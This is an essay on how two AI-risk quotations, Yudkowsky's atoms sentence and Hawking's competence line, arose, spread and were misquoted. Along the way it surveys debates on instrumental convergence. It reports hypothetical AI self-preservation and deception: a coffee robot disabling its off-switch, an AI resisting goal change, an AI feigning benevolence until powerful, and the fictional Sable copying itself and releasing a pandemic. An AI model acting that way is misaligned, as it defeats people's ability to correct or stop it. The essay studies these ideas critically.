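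Hawking had also put his name to a jointly written text before. In March 2014 about thirty people met at Tegmark's house to discuss the new institute, and the physicist Frank Wilczek suggested a newspaper article about the risks of AI. Tegmark recruited Hawking and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, to write it with him and Wilczek. The article went through many edits, but the New York Times and several other papers turned it down. Tegmark then posted it on his Huffington Post blog, and it reached the top of the front page. *Hawking on AI*, a post on LessWrong, links to what seems to be nearly the same text in The Independent. The headline there named Hawking, so the public could take a text that four people had agreed on as his.

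By the summer of 2015 he was on the institute's scientific advisory board, and the teacher had asked him about a letter the institute had drafted. It would have been natural for him to ask Tegmark for a paragraph, especially since he wrote at 15 words a minute, but no direct evidence shows that he did.

The dates don't show whether Pogue's conversation with Tegmark came before or after Hawking's answer. Hawking could have written his answer between late July and early October. Pogue's column mentions a letter on autonomous weapons that the institute released on 27 July, so he finished the column after the letter's release.

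The ant example seems to have come from Tegmark. The contrast between malice and competence could have come from either man, but the other similarities make it more likely than not that the answer as a whole drew on something Tegmark had written. An old e-mail or a recording of a talk from early 2015 could easily overturn this conclusion.

Hawking published the paragraph as his own view, so it is fair to hold him to it, whoever drafted it. But the argument's appearance in both Hawking and Tegmark isn't evidence that two eminent physicists arrived at it separately, because both versions come from the same paragraph.

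### The posthumous book

Hawking died in March 2018, and his last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, came out that October. According to the publisher's note, it draws on an "enormous personal archive" of his speeches, interviews and essays, and his colleagues, family and estate helped complete it after his death. In the chapter on AI, Hawking (2018) repeats the line and the anthill analogy with only the punctuation changed.

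Much of that chapter is older material. It repeats two remarks Hawking had made to another questioner on Reddit, that machines might come to exceed our intelligence by more than ours exceeds that of snails, and that Einstein was smarter than his parents. It also lists things a superintelligence might do, such as outsmarting financial markets and out-inventing human researchers. Tegmark has the same list in *Life 3.0*, and the most likely common source is the 2014 article. Hawking's book therefore doesn't help establish who first wrote the competence line, though it does suggest that those who looked after his papers regarded it as his.

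The book leaves out the teacher, "You're right" and the advice about students. Hawking now introduces the line by saying that superintelligent AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Readers of the book can't tell that "competence" was once a reply to someone worried about faulty programs. Three paragraphs earlier, Hawking also writes that AI could develop "a will of its own" in conflict with ours, which sounds much more like the Terminator. The Washington Times (2018) quoted the two sentences with only an ellipsis between them.

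### Hanlon's razor

The competence line resembles an older saying, "Never attribute to malice that which is adequately explained by stupidity." People call it Hanlon's razor, after Robert Hanlon, who contributed it to a book of jokes about Murphy's law in 1980. A razor here is a rule of thumb for ruling out unnecessary explanations. For example, if the council loses your objection to a new road, a clerk probably misplaced it by accident, not out of a grudge against you.

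Hawking also rejects malice, but he names competence where Hanlon named stupidity. Suppose the council reads your objection carefully, overrules it, and builds the road through your garden on time and within budget. Nobody there hates you or has made a mistake. There is no sign that Hawking had Hanlon's razor in mind, and he was warning about future harm, whereas the razor helps to explain harm that has already happened.

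The teacher's view was much closer to Hanlon's. If the danger comes from edge cases a program handles badly, a more capable program should be safer because it will handle more of them well. Hawking's view implies the opposite for any machine whose goals conflict with ours, since every improvement makes it better at achieving its goals. Someone who remembers only that the danger isn't malice could hold either view, and wouldn't know whether to be reassured or alarmed by a more capable model.

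Still, both sayings can be true of the same disaster. A machine's makers are more likely to give it a wrong goal through carelessness than out of spite. In his conversation with Pogue, Tegmark mentions King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, then found that he couldn't eat and turned his daughter to gold by hugging her. Midas was stupid but meant no harm, and the magic did exactly what he had asked.

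## How the two sentences spread and were altered

Hawking's answer was in the newspapers within days. The atoms sentence took more than sixteen years to get from Yudkowsky's draft to a news magazine, and its early readers were mostly people already interested in the subject. Journalists generally quoted Hawking accurately but explained his meaning wrongly. People who quoted the atoms sentence, including Yudkowsky himself, tended to understand it but get the words slightly wrong.

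### The institute's paper of 2010

In 2010 Yudkowsky and six co-authors wrote a short paper to interest possible collaborators in the Singularity Institute. They call it "a very quick introduction" and invite readers to become co-authors or visiting fellows. The paper does not include "The AI does not hate you", although that is the institute's most striking line. Under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice", they argue from the scarcity of energy and do not mention the atoms in people's bodies.

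They may have left the line out because they wanted "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling". In the 2008 chapter, the line ends a story about couriers and vials of protein. The paper has no story, and it cites Omohundro, whose work a sceptical academic could look up, for the claim that AIs may have other uses for the resources that keep people alive. Readers could still have found the sentence through the recommended reading list, where Yudkowsky's chapter is the first item.

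Yudkowsky and his colleagues also warn in the paper that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful, because it could not pursue its goals if people destroyed it first. It would not have to hate anyone to do this. An indifferent AI might therefore be hard to recognise, although the atoms sentence can give the impression that its coldness would be obvious.

Their remedy was to develop Friendly AI. They thought a global treaty restricting AI would be hard to enforce, because AI's benefits were so large and anyone who went ahead would gain an advantage over the rest. Yudkowsky later wanted something very similar to such a treaty, and he used the atoms sentence to help explain why.

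### Wikipedia and a book title

Wikipedia introduced the sentence to people who had never heard of the institute. An early copy of its article *Friendly artificial intelligence*, whose latest footnote dates from September 2014, lacks the sentence. In that copy, Yudkowsky calls for Friendly AI "to mitigate the existential threat of hostile intelligences". A later copy, whose newest reference is from December 2015, has "existential risk from advanced artificial intelligence" instead, followed by the atoms sentence exactly as he wrote it in 2006. An editor must have added the sentence after mid-September 2014, probably within about two years.

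So before the change, Wikipedia attributed to Yudkowsky a fear of hostile machines, the idea his sentence rejects. Editors also rewrote a nearby line about the drives Omohundro expects advanced AIs to have. In the earlier copy, these drives lead an AI to act in ways that range "from the disobedient to the dangerously unethical". In the copy with the quotation, they lead to "undesired behavior". Disobedience involves understanding an order and refusing it, but a machine can behave in undesired ways without having any attitude to anyone.

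The article quoted the sentence without the paragraph that originally surrounded it. The editors introduced it with "He explains", but the sentence explains little without the paragraph's references to nanotechnology and a rearranged solar system.

*The AI does not hate you* (Chivers, 2019) took its title from the first half of the sentence. The book introduces general readers to the rationalists, a loose community that tries to reason better than most people and worries a good deal about AI. Many of them met through LessWrong. Chivers's literary agency, Janklow & Nesbit, promised popular science and a look at "a very strange and occasionally sinister internet subculture". In *Book review*, a member of the community found the portrait sympathetic and the explanation of AI risk simple enough for a broad audience.

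In a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), Chivers credits the rationalists with getting "sensible, grown-up people" to discuss whether AI might end humanity. He also sees a small chance that people will one day think Yudkowsky, Bostrom, an e-mail list and LessWrong saved the world. His title uses the sentence to refer to the rationalists as much as to an argument.

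The title also changes the meaning more than a misquotation would, because "The AI Does Not Hate You" is reassuring on its own. Readers who know the rest of the sentence will see the joke, but someone browsing in a bookshop might expect a book about why there is nothing to worry about. The paperback came out in January 2021 as Hachette's *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2021), a reference to Douglas Adams's comic novel. Perhaps the publisher decided that half a quotation is a poor title for readers who don't know the other half, but this is a guess. Hachette begins its own description of the paperback by asking whether paperclips are going to destroy life as we know it. The synopsis in Bookshare's *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy* still has the atoms sentence near the top, with one word missing.

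### Yudkowsky misquotes himself

On 29 March 2023 Yudkowsky published an essay in TIME. The Future of Life Institute had just released an open letter asking laboratories to stop training the most powerful AI systems for six months, and he thought this was far too little. In the extracts that readers discussed in a forum thread, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he points out that AI took more than 60 years to get from the first idea to its present abilities. He says that making superhuman AI safe could easily take at least half as long, or 30 years.

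In the essay he puts the atoms sentence in quotation marks, as something already well known, and gets it wrong.

| Version | Order of feelings | Joined by | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's draft, 2006 | Hate, then love | "but" | "made out of atoms which it can use for something else" |
| Synopsis of Chivers's retitled book, Bookshare | Hate, then love | "but" | "made of atoms which it can use for something else" |
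| Yudkowsky's essay, TIME, 2023 | Love, then hate | "and" | "made of atoms it can use for something else" |

He was probably quoting from memory, but the changes fit the essay. In the 2006 version, he first reassures readers that the AI does not hate them, then takes back the reassurance with "but". In the essay, he has just said that the most likely result is an AI that does not care for people or for sentient life in general, so it is natural to deny love first and then add the atoms with "and", as further bad news.

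The words he put before the quotation, "Absent that caring", make a bigger difference. Unlike readers of a book title, readers of TIME learned that the sentence describes an AI that nobody has managed to make care about people. He adds that someone could in principle build an AI that did care, but nobody currently knows how.

His conclusion had changed more than his wording. In 2010 he and his colleagues used the danger of indifference to recruit people to build a better AI. By 2023 he wanted everyone to stop, and the full title of his essay ended "We Need to Shut it All Down". The atoms sentence is compatible with either policy. The choice between them depends on how hard it is to make an AI care, and he had become much more pessimistic about that.

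According to a commenter in the *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thread, someone asked about the essay at a White House press briefing. The commenter thought the clip looked like a scene from *Don't Look Up*, a film in which astronomers can't get politicians to take a comet seriously. A question about the essay doesn't mean an official repeated the sentence, but the 2008 chapter had never come up at such a briefing.

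### A prime number of stones

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it reached the New York Times best-seller list the next month. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) calls it an attempt to explain a grim outlook to a broad audience. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks it is easily the most accessible account of Yudkowsky's beliefs. In a blog post with the same title as the book, he gives much of the credit to Soares, who seems to have softened Yudkowsky's brusque style.

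They put the argument in a new way for these readers. In a passage from the fifth chapter, which Collier quotes in her review, *More Was Possible*, they write that creating a world in which people thrive is not "the best, most efficient way to fulfill strange alien purposes". They say a superintelligence would therefore not happen to create one, any more than we would happen to make sure our houses always contained a prime number of stones.

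A prime number, such as 7 or 13, can be divided exactly only by 1 and itself. Builders have nothing against primes. If a house has about 10,000 stones, the chance that the number is prime is roughly one in nine, so a street will usually have a few such houses. But the chance that ten houses in a row will all have a prime number of stones is about one in three and a half billion, and nobody would expect it unless the builders were counting. Yudkowsky and Soares think human happiness is at least as unlikely to turn up in an AI's plans unless something in the AI is aiming at it. Critics dispute that people matter as little to an AI's purposes as primes do to a builder's, and the comparison doesn't establish it.

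In the atoms sentence, the AI has a use for people, like a builder who wants rabbit hair for his plaster. In the 2025 version, with the stones, the builder has drawn up the best plan he can think of for the whole meadow, and it includes no rabbits. He might kill them for their hair, bury them by accident, or fence off their food. The objection that human bodies make poor raw material therefore doesn't apply to this version.

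*Resources for Chapter 5*, on the book's website, states more plainly that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and that an AI is unlikely to care about us even a little. Yudkowsky and Soares need the second claim as well, because a very powerful AI that cared a little might keep us alive if doing so took few of its resources.

Yudkowsky and Soares also reject a hope that consoled Yudkowsky when he was eighteen, that if humanity died, it would at least die giving birth to something greater. In an extract in Overcoming Bias' *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, they say it is easy to imagine the AI living joyfully after we are gone and laughing at the humour of the universe, but they don't expect it to, any more than they expect it to count stones. They think a machine could feel joy, but only if people had carefully made it able to.

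The book also contains a long story about an AI called Sable, which causes deaths in more than one way. As Kraus summarises it, Sable steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic, invents microscopic factories, and covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels. The plague is a means to an end, but a line in SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* then supposes that the survivors are "left alive to die of the side effects" of the AI's other work. Earlier in the story, Sable reasons that "People are also resources", which sounds like the atoms sentence. At that stage, though, Sable is gathering assets such as money, and people are presumably more useful to it as helpers than as a source of atoms.

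Most admirers and critics of the book still think of the older wording. Collier gives the atoms sentence in brackets as "the memetic quote", the one people pass on, and complains that the core argument has hardly changed since 2008 although the technology has. A blogger's mostly favourable *Book review* gives the default outcome as "that the atoms all get used for something else". The reviewer uses the phrase without quotation marks or a source, so he evidently expects his readers to know it.

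Other reviewers missed the point about feelings. A New Statesman review (2025) says Yudkowsky came to admit that "malign AI" was possible, and compares the superintelligence in the book to Cthulhu, H. P. Lovecraft's monster. The comparison is better than the word "malign", since Lovecraft's monsters are frightening largely because people mean nothing to them. But the review then says that the creature's only interaction with humanity is to wipe us out, which makes extermination sound like its purpose. It could instead be a side effect, as when a builder destroys a warren to build a house.

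### Hawking in the press

The competence line spread much more easily because reporters already knew that anything Hawking said about AI was news, and his answer was short enough to print.

The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* quoted four of the six sentences in Hawking's answer, including the whole anthill example. The reporter explained them by saying that computers could become "so competent that they kill us by accident". This is nearly right, because the engineer isn't trying to kill ants. But an accident is something a person would have avoided had he seen it coming, and Hawking's engineer may know about the anthill and go ahead anyway. Hawking was disagreeing with the teacher, who had expected accidents.

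The Independent's headline said AI could wipe out humanity "when it gets too clever" and left out the goals. The article also reported Hawking as saying that humans might one day become cleverer than their creators, where the reporter must have meant machines.

The technology site eTeknix made a worse error in Allen's report, *Professor Stephen Hawking is Scared of AI “Incompetence”*. The headline puts the opposite of Hawking's word in quotation marks, although the first paragraph has the correct word. Allen seems to have noticed a problem, because the article then says that Hawking "also" warned of robots that are too efficient. It concludes that we are in trouble unless we find a middle ground between too little competence and too much.

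Most people worry about incompetent machines, so a hurried reader can easily misread "competence" as "incompetence". But Allen invented the middle ground, in which an AI has the right amount of skill. Hawking wanted an AI's goals to match ours, and if they did, he would presumably have welcomed all the skill it could get. Allen also attributes to Hawking a question about unemployment that a Reddit user had asked him.

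The World Economic Forum's summary, *Stephen Hawking*, gives the answers almost in full but replaces the questions with short ones. The teacher's long message about the Terminator, the students and the open letter becomes "Is Artificial Intelligence evil?" Hawking's reply now starts at "The real risk", without the words in which he agreed with the teacher about the media. His last sentence still includes "Please encourage your students", but without the teacher's message, readers can't tell whose students he means.

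The shortened question makes the competence line read as a verdict on AI in general, although Hawking wrote it for someone who already thought that software has no evil motives. Another shortened question was more misleading. In the World Economic Forum version, Hawking is asked whether we should watch out for AI's threats now or "only in the distant future", and he answers, "The latter." A few lines later he says that the problem might take decades to solve and that research should start today. He can't have meant that the matter could wait, so the shortening must have changed what his answer appeared to mean. The headline was about a different remark, that technology seems to be driving inequality.

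Yudkowsky's supporters were still delighted. On LessWrong, a donor to the Singularity Institute called the session a huge success and said AI risk was now officially mainstream. He was especially pleased that an article on a popular gadget website had mentioned Omohundro, and he singled out the line about malice and competence as a quotation he liked.

### Why people repeat them

The reasons these two sentences caught on are largely a matter of interpretation, but the misquotations offer a clue. People who misquote the atoms sentence drop small words and change the order, but they keep "hate", "love", "atoms" and "something else", which suggests that these are the parts people remember.

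People who have seen films about killer robots want to know how the machine feels about us. Yudkowsky appears to answer this question by ruling out both hatred and love, which leaves no feelings to appeal to. He then turns to what the reader, whom he addresses as "you", is made of and how the AI could use it. In the 2010 paper, he and his colleagues made much the same argument by saying that "human survival requires scarce resources", but it was the sentence about hatred that gave a book its title.

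Hawking's example is even easier to understand because it requires no science. Nearly everyone has stepped on an ant without thinking about it, while few people have much feeling for what an atom is. But Hawking's name probably did more than the ants to spread the competence line. Tegmark had told the same story to Scientific American before Hawking's answer appeared, but people quote Hawking's version. The teacher had also denied, on the same Reddit page, that AI would have evil motives, but The Independent called the teacher "a questioner". Yudkowsky was not famous outside his field for most of the years when his sentence was spreading, so its success depended on its wording.

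In LessWrong's discussion of Hawking's session, one reader wished for a version of a long Yudkowsky essay that would fit into a Reddit post, and wrote one there. In the essay, a genie is asked to get your mother out of a burning building and does so by blowing the building up. Another reader replied that he had never liked the essay, because Yudkowsky asserted that there are three kinds of genie and then described one example instead of giving an argument. He said his own mother had been a perfectly safe genie when he was five, as long as he told her which flavour of ice cream he wanted.

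## The mistakes they were meant to correct

Both sentences contradict the idea that a dangerous AI must hate people, as the Reddit teacher's students seem to have believed. They also contradict the idea that an AI with no hatred or ambition must be safe. The first idea is familiar from films. The second comes mostly from scientists, some very distinguished, and is much harder to answer.

### Hollywood's machines

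The Singularity Institute criticized Hollywood's portrayal of AI five years before Yudkowsky wrote the atoms sentence. According to *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), its introduction for newcomers, the AIs in films are "hostile in human ways", and even make speeches justifying themselves to the hero. Human hostility depends on elaborate brain machinery that took millions of years to evolve, and it won't appear in a computer program by itself.

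The institute thought this mistake would lead programmers to guard against the wrong fault. Someone who expects a rebellion will build restraints, when he should be making sure that the AI wants the right things to begin with. But the introduction also warns against assuming that an AI will have people's good qualities. It gives the example of an AI whose ultimate goal is to paint cars green. If the factory switches to red, the AI will resist any attempt to change its goal, because with a new goal it would paint fewer cars green. It does this without any hostility toward the factory's managers. The institute thought at the time that preventing this would take relatively little work, but it later became less optimistic.

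The pizza argument suits programs that people write line by line. It is weaker for today's language models, which learn from human writing and sometimes produce hostile text that nobody asked for.

In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky takes his example from *The Matrix*. Agent Smith, an AI, seems calm until he interrogates a human prisoner. Then he vents his disgust with humanity, and his face shows it as a person's would. Yudkowsky attributes this portrayal to the way people evolved to predict one another, by imagining themselves in the other person's place. This works well when the other mind resembles their own, but people still do it when the other mind is a machine.

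He compares this to the covers of old science-fiction magazines, on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and treated this as a fact about her that even an insect would notice, presumably without ever reasoning that insects are attracted to women. In the same way, a scriptwriter who would resent being a servant can give a robot his own resentment.

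HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is closer to Hawking's engineer than to Agent Smith, because it turns on the crew to save itself and shows little sign of hating them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, think such films help audiences to imagine losing control of AI, but also make the danger seem to belong with superhero villains. If they are right, the idea of a hateful machine leads some people to fear the wrong thing, while others see that the idea is silly and stop worrying.

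### Uncomp

Yudkowsky cited an experiment mainly about God to show that people imagine machines as human even when they know better. Barrett and Keil (1996), in *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, asked students to describe God as they conceived of him, assuming that he exists. Of the 18 who answered, 17 said God knows everything, and 17 said he can do several mental things at once.

The students also listened to eight stories of about 100 words each. In one, a boy catches his leg between two rocks in a river and prays. God is answering another prayer in another part of the world, but before long he pushes one of the rocks and the boy gets free. The students then heard a list of statements and had about two seconds per statement to mark whether it was in the story. Some were plain facts, such as that the boy was swimming alone. Others implied that God has human limits, for instance that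 he had just finished answering another prayer when he helped the boy. The story doesn't include this, and a God who can answer every prayer at once has no need to finish one first. The students were wrong about statements of this kind 61 per cent of the time.

Fifteen other students heard the stories with a supercomputer called Uncomp in God's place. Barrett and Keil told them that the United Nations had built it, that its sensors and effectors covered every square centimetre of the Earth, and that it never moved and could do many things at once. In a quiz on this description, 14 of the 15 got everything right and the other made one mistake. Yet some later recalled, wrongly, that Uncomp moved about in the stories.

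In another version, the main characters were three invented beings called Mog, Beebo and Swek, with powers much like God's. These students had the stories and descriptions in front of them and could take as long as they liked.

| Main character | Right about the character's limits | Right about plain facts |
|---|---|---|
| God | 38.8% | 86.2% |
| Uncomp | 49.1% | 81.5% |
| Mog, Beebo and Swek | 85.6% | 92.6% |

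Yudkowsky concluded that people who consciously believe an AI is unlike a human "still visualize scenarios as if the AI were anthropomorphic". The evidence for this is weaker than he suggests. The Uncomp group got about 50 per cent of the answers right, almost exactly what they would have got by tossing a coin, whereas students did clearly worse than chance with God. The Uncomp group may have pictured a human-like computer, or they may have been confused, and Barrett and Keil allow that the idea of Uncomp was perhaps too new and complicated to apply.

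Yudkowsky also mentions people retelling the stories in their own words, but they retold only the ones about God. Thirteen students wrote 52 retellings, and half gave God human limits that were not in the original. One student compared God to Santa Claus, who gets to every house in one night.

In *Anthropomorphism in God concepts*, Westh (2011) argues that the stories themselves encourage the mistake. In the river story, God helps the boy "though" he is answering another prayer far away, and the word makes sense only if being busy elsewhere would normally delay him. A student who infers that God had to finish the other prayer first may simply be following the wording. Westh suggests rerunning the experiment without such hints, which he expects would reduce the effect but not remove it. Heiphetz and Lane (2016) reviewed later research and still found that adults distinguish God's mind from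 human minds much less in their implicit responses than in what they say they believe. Their review supports Barrett and Keil's findings about God, but it isn't evidence about computers.

More importantly for the atoms sentence, the questions in these experiments were about place, attention and the senses, not about whether Uncomp hated anyone. Barrett and Keil had even told the students that Uncomp had one program for ethics and another for emotions, so a student who imagined it feeling disgust would not have been mistaken.

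The experiments hint at how to correct such errors. Barrett and Keil asked one group to think of God as "radically different from a human", but this group did no better than students given no such instruction. The students who did well had a specific description to look at. If the same is true of AI, telling people it isn't human will achieve little, and describing what it would do, as Hawking did with the dam, should work better.

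### Pinker's objection

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, dislikes the film villains as much as Yudkowsky does, but he thinks that people who worry about AI believe in them. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) accuses them of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argues that intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." In his account, despots want to rule because natural selection gave humans brain circuits that respond to testosterone, and a machine without that history has no reason to want to depose its makers.

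Yudkowsky accepts nearly all of this. He and Soares use the same gap between ability and goals to argue that a very clever machine needn't care about people, while Pinker uses it to argue that such a machine needn't want to conquer them. Both conclusions follow, and both can be true of the same machine. If it neither wants to conquer people nor cares about them, its effect on them depends on what it does want.

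Pinker himself comes close to filling this gap with a human trait. He says it is telling that so few prophets of doom imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to kill innocent people. But removing aggression from a mind doesn't make it kind. Most women who don't want to kill anyone don't just lack testosterone; they also care about other people, and natural selection helped produce that too.

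Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, quoted Pinker's argument in 2017 and added another writer's claim that an AI can't want anything until it has feelings. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, replied that a bulldozer can wreck a city without feelings if someone wedges the throttle forward with a shoe. On its myths page, the Future of Life Institute points out that a person chased by a heat-seeking missile would not be comforted by the thought that machines can't have goals. The missile is the better example because it keeps correcting its course towards the target, while the bulldozer just goes forward. But neither machine shows the behaviour that most needs explaining, which is trying to stop someone from switching it off.

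Torres also quotes an exasperated AI safety researcher who wanted someone to tell Pinker to read anything on the subject that wasn't a news story. Pinker had plainly done so by 2019, because his *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* separates the old fear that computers will want to dominate us from a newer one, that they will harm us by accident while single-mindedly pursuing a goal we gave them. His first example is an AI that is told to maintain the water level behind a dam and floods a town, without caring about the people who drown.

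Pinker calls such stories "self-refuting". They require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge of everything without testing it, and an AI clever enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what people meant. He considers balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker intends to be part of intelligence.

Pinker's point about the stupid AI fits poorly with his earlier argument that being smart is not the same as wanting something. If that argument is right, an AI could understand that nobody wanted the town flooded and flood it anyway. His point about the engineers is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the AI's good sense. Engineers have made machines much safer by learning from accidents, and he says the rates of death in industry, transport and the home have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their twentieth-century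 peaks. But this method works only if accidents are small enough to learn from and there is enough time between them.

Pinker expected plenty of time. In 2015 he called progress in AI "hype-defyingly slow", and in 2019 he wrote that AI systems were limited to problems that required no abstract or step-by-step reasoning. His expectation has held up poorly, because AI systems have since become good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

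### The coffee robot

*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, makes an argument much like Pinker's. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight for dominance but don't make it want to. As examples of intelligence without a drive to dominate, they cite orangutans, which live mostly alone, and female elephants, which cooperate without a clear hierarchy. People associate intelligence with dominance, they argue, because humans descend from quarrelsome primates. AI did not have to evolve a survival instinct, so it can serve "whatever goals we set for it".

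Stuart Russell objected in an online discussion of the article. He described a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. Somebody might switch it off before it gets there, but it has a button that disables that person first. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, even if the risk of being switched off is tiny. Russell said he had given the robot no hatred, love of power or survival instinct.

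LeCun did not dispute the calculation, but replied that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, so one can switch it off then. This answer is better than it may seem, because an AI with modest goals has little reason to do anything drastic, and designers could keep its tasks small. But a robot that fetches one cup of coffee isn't worth much. A company would pay far more for an AI that could run a factory for ten years, and that AI would have reason to stay switched on the whole time.

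LeCun replied mainly that the designers would have to be unbelievably stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and incompetent not to have a way of correcting the goal later. He compared this to building cars without brakes. Zador added that attacking people would be dangerous for the robot, since they would fight back. He thought killing someone for coffee was like answering 642 and −638 when asked for two numbers that add up to 4, which is a solution but not one anybody would naturally choose.

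Russell answered that companies do install bad goals, and LeCun himself gave an example when he said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier because of the side effects. Russell thought this showed that Facebook had given a very powerful system the wrong goal, while LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of a company noticing a problem and fixing it. They were both right about Facebook. The company could change its software because the software had no way to prevent it, and the two men disagreed about whether this would remain true of much more capable machines.

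The dispute is mostly about how people will build AI. LeCun accepted that nobody can foresee all the effects of a goal, and that designers must therefore be able to change it. He thought the remaining disagreement was about the risk that people would build a machine powerful enough to threaten everyone, with a bad goal that nobody could change. Summarising the discussion, Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting the goals right, while Russell would not.

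They did disagree a little about motives. LeCun claimed that instrumental goals drive behaviour much less than built-in ones do, and cited orangutans again. Orangutans show that an intelligent animal can lack a drive to dominate, but not that a machine built to get results would lack one too. *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* doubts that anyone significantly changed their mind, and argues that they should have discussed how probable it is that seeking power is the best strategy.

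Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar division among 111 people with training or experience in AI. Those who expected future AIs to be tools without their own goals tended to think that people could always switch them off and that the danger was exaggerated. Those who expected AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe. Overall, 37 per cent agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, and 51 per cent agreed that advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives.

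The respondents who worried least also tended to know least about the arguments. About 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for Russell's point, or knew only the term. (Field's abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of it, which contradicts this.) But only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and people who already find a danger plausible are more likely to read about it, so ignorance may not be why the others worry less.

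The two sentences work well against Pinker's original argument, because Hawking's engineer and Yudkowsky's AI both cause harm without any wish to dominate. But neither sentence answers LeCun. Both describe what happens once a powerful AI has the wrong goal, and he thinks competent engineers won't let an AI reach that point.

### Attempts to measure persuasion

No study found so far has tested either sentence, or the anthill example, on readers. The closest is a set of informal polls by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 570 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated the chance again.

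AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes an argument similar to the competence line, called "competent non-aligned agents". It says that people will build AIs that pursue goals, will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and will make the AIs competent enough to get their way. This argument raised people's estimates of the risk less than arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control. But the main poll divided 500 people among eleven arguments, so only about 45 would have read each one, and the ranking could easily change in another poll.

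The arguments had little effect overall. In the main poll, 20 per cent of people raised their estimates, 15 per cent lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 per cent. One of the eleven was a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and people rated it the third most compelling.

Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four of 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about human extinction did worst, which suggests that the atoms sentence would be a poor way to start a mass movement. But the survey did not measure whether the messages corrected mistakes about how AI works, which a message can do even if it doesn't get people to sign a petition.

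Kestin and Soares studied people who heard the argument at much greater length. In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answered Kestin's objections in a longer conversation, and then took questions from the audience. They matched the before and after survey answers of 89 people. The median estimate of the risk of extinction or something similarly bad, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent, but people chose from broad ranges and the median moved up by only one range. The average rose by about 6 percentage points, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answers.

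There was no comparison group, and people who go to a talk with that title on a weekday evening are not typical of the public. Some may also have felt they should give the answer the speaker wanted, although the survey was anonymous. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have taken more notice of one of Kestin's objections, that models trained on human writing might be better placed to understand human goals.

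## How indifference can lead to harm

The atoms sentence and the competence line are short versions of the same argument. Written out, it has five premises:

1. The AI pursues some goal in the world.
2. That goal gives people no weight.
3. More resources would help the AI to reach the goal.
4. People depend on some of those resources, or consist of them.
5. The AI is able to take them.

The conclusion is that the AI will take the resources and people will die. This doesn't quite follow from the premises as stated, because even a builder who is indifferent to rabbits will spare their warren if building around it is cheaper. So the premise about resources has to mean that the AI gains more than it loses by taking them. Several of the objections depend on this point.

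The premise that an AI has a goal is less obvious than it looks. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues expected many AIs to end up maximising something. In their example, competition between AIs would favour those that made the most copies of themselves, and these would rather spend resources on copies than on people. This argument doesn't settle whether today's models pursue goals in this way.

### Why different goals call for the same things

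The premise about resources is meant to hold for almost any goal, including ones that sound harmless. Steve Omohundro gave the best-known early defence of this in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, explain his reasoning with a machine that always takes the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. Like Russell's coffee robot, it protects itself, and like the AI that paints cars green, it resists a change of goal. It also collects steel, energy and computers, because they let it make more paperclips.

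In 2012 Bostrom turned this into a general claim, the instrumental convergence thesis. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) quotes his definition: some things would make an agent more likely to reach its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's examples include survival, better technology and resources. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had already suggested that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved mathematical conjecture, might consume the Earth to build more computers.

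A modest goal may have no natural stopping point either. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* mentions a superintelligence that only wants to keep a single button pressed. A brick could hold the button down, but it might fall off. A wall around the brick would make this less likely, and guards would protect the wall. A machine that cares only about the button has no reason to stop at the brick.

### Dividing a hundred units

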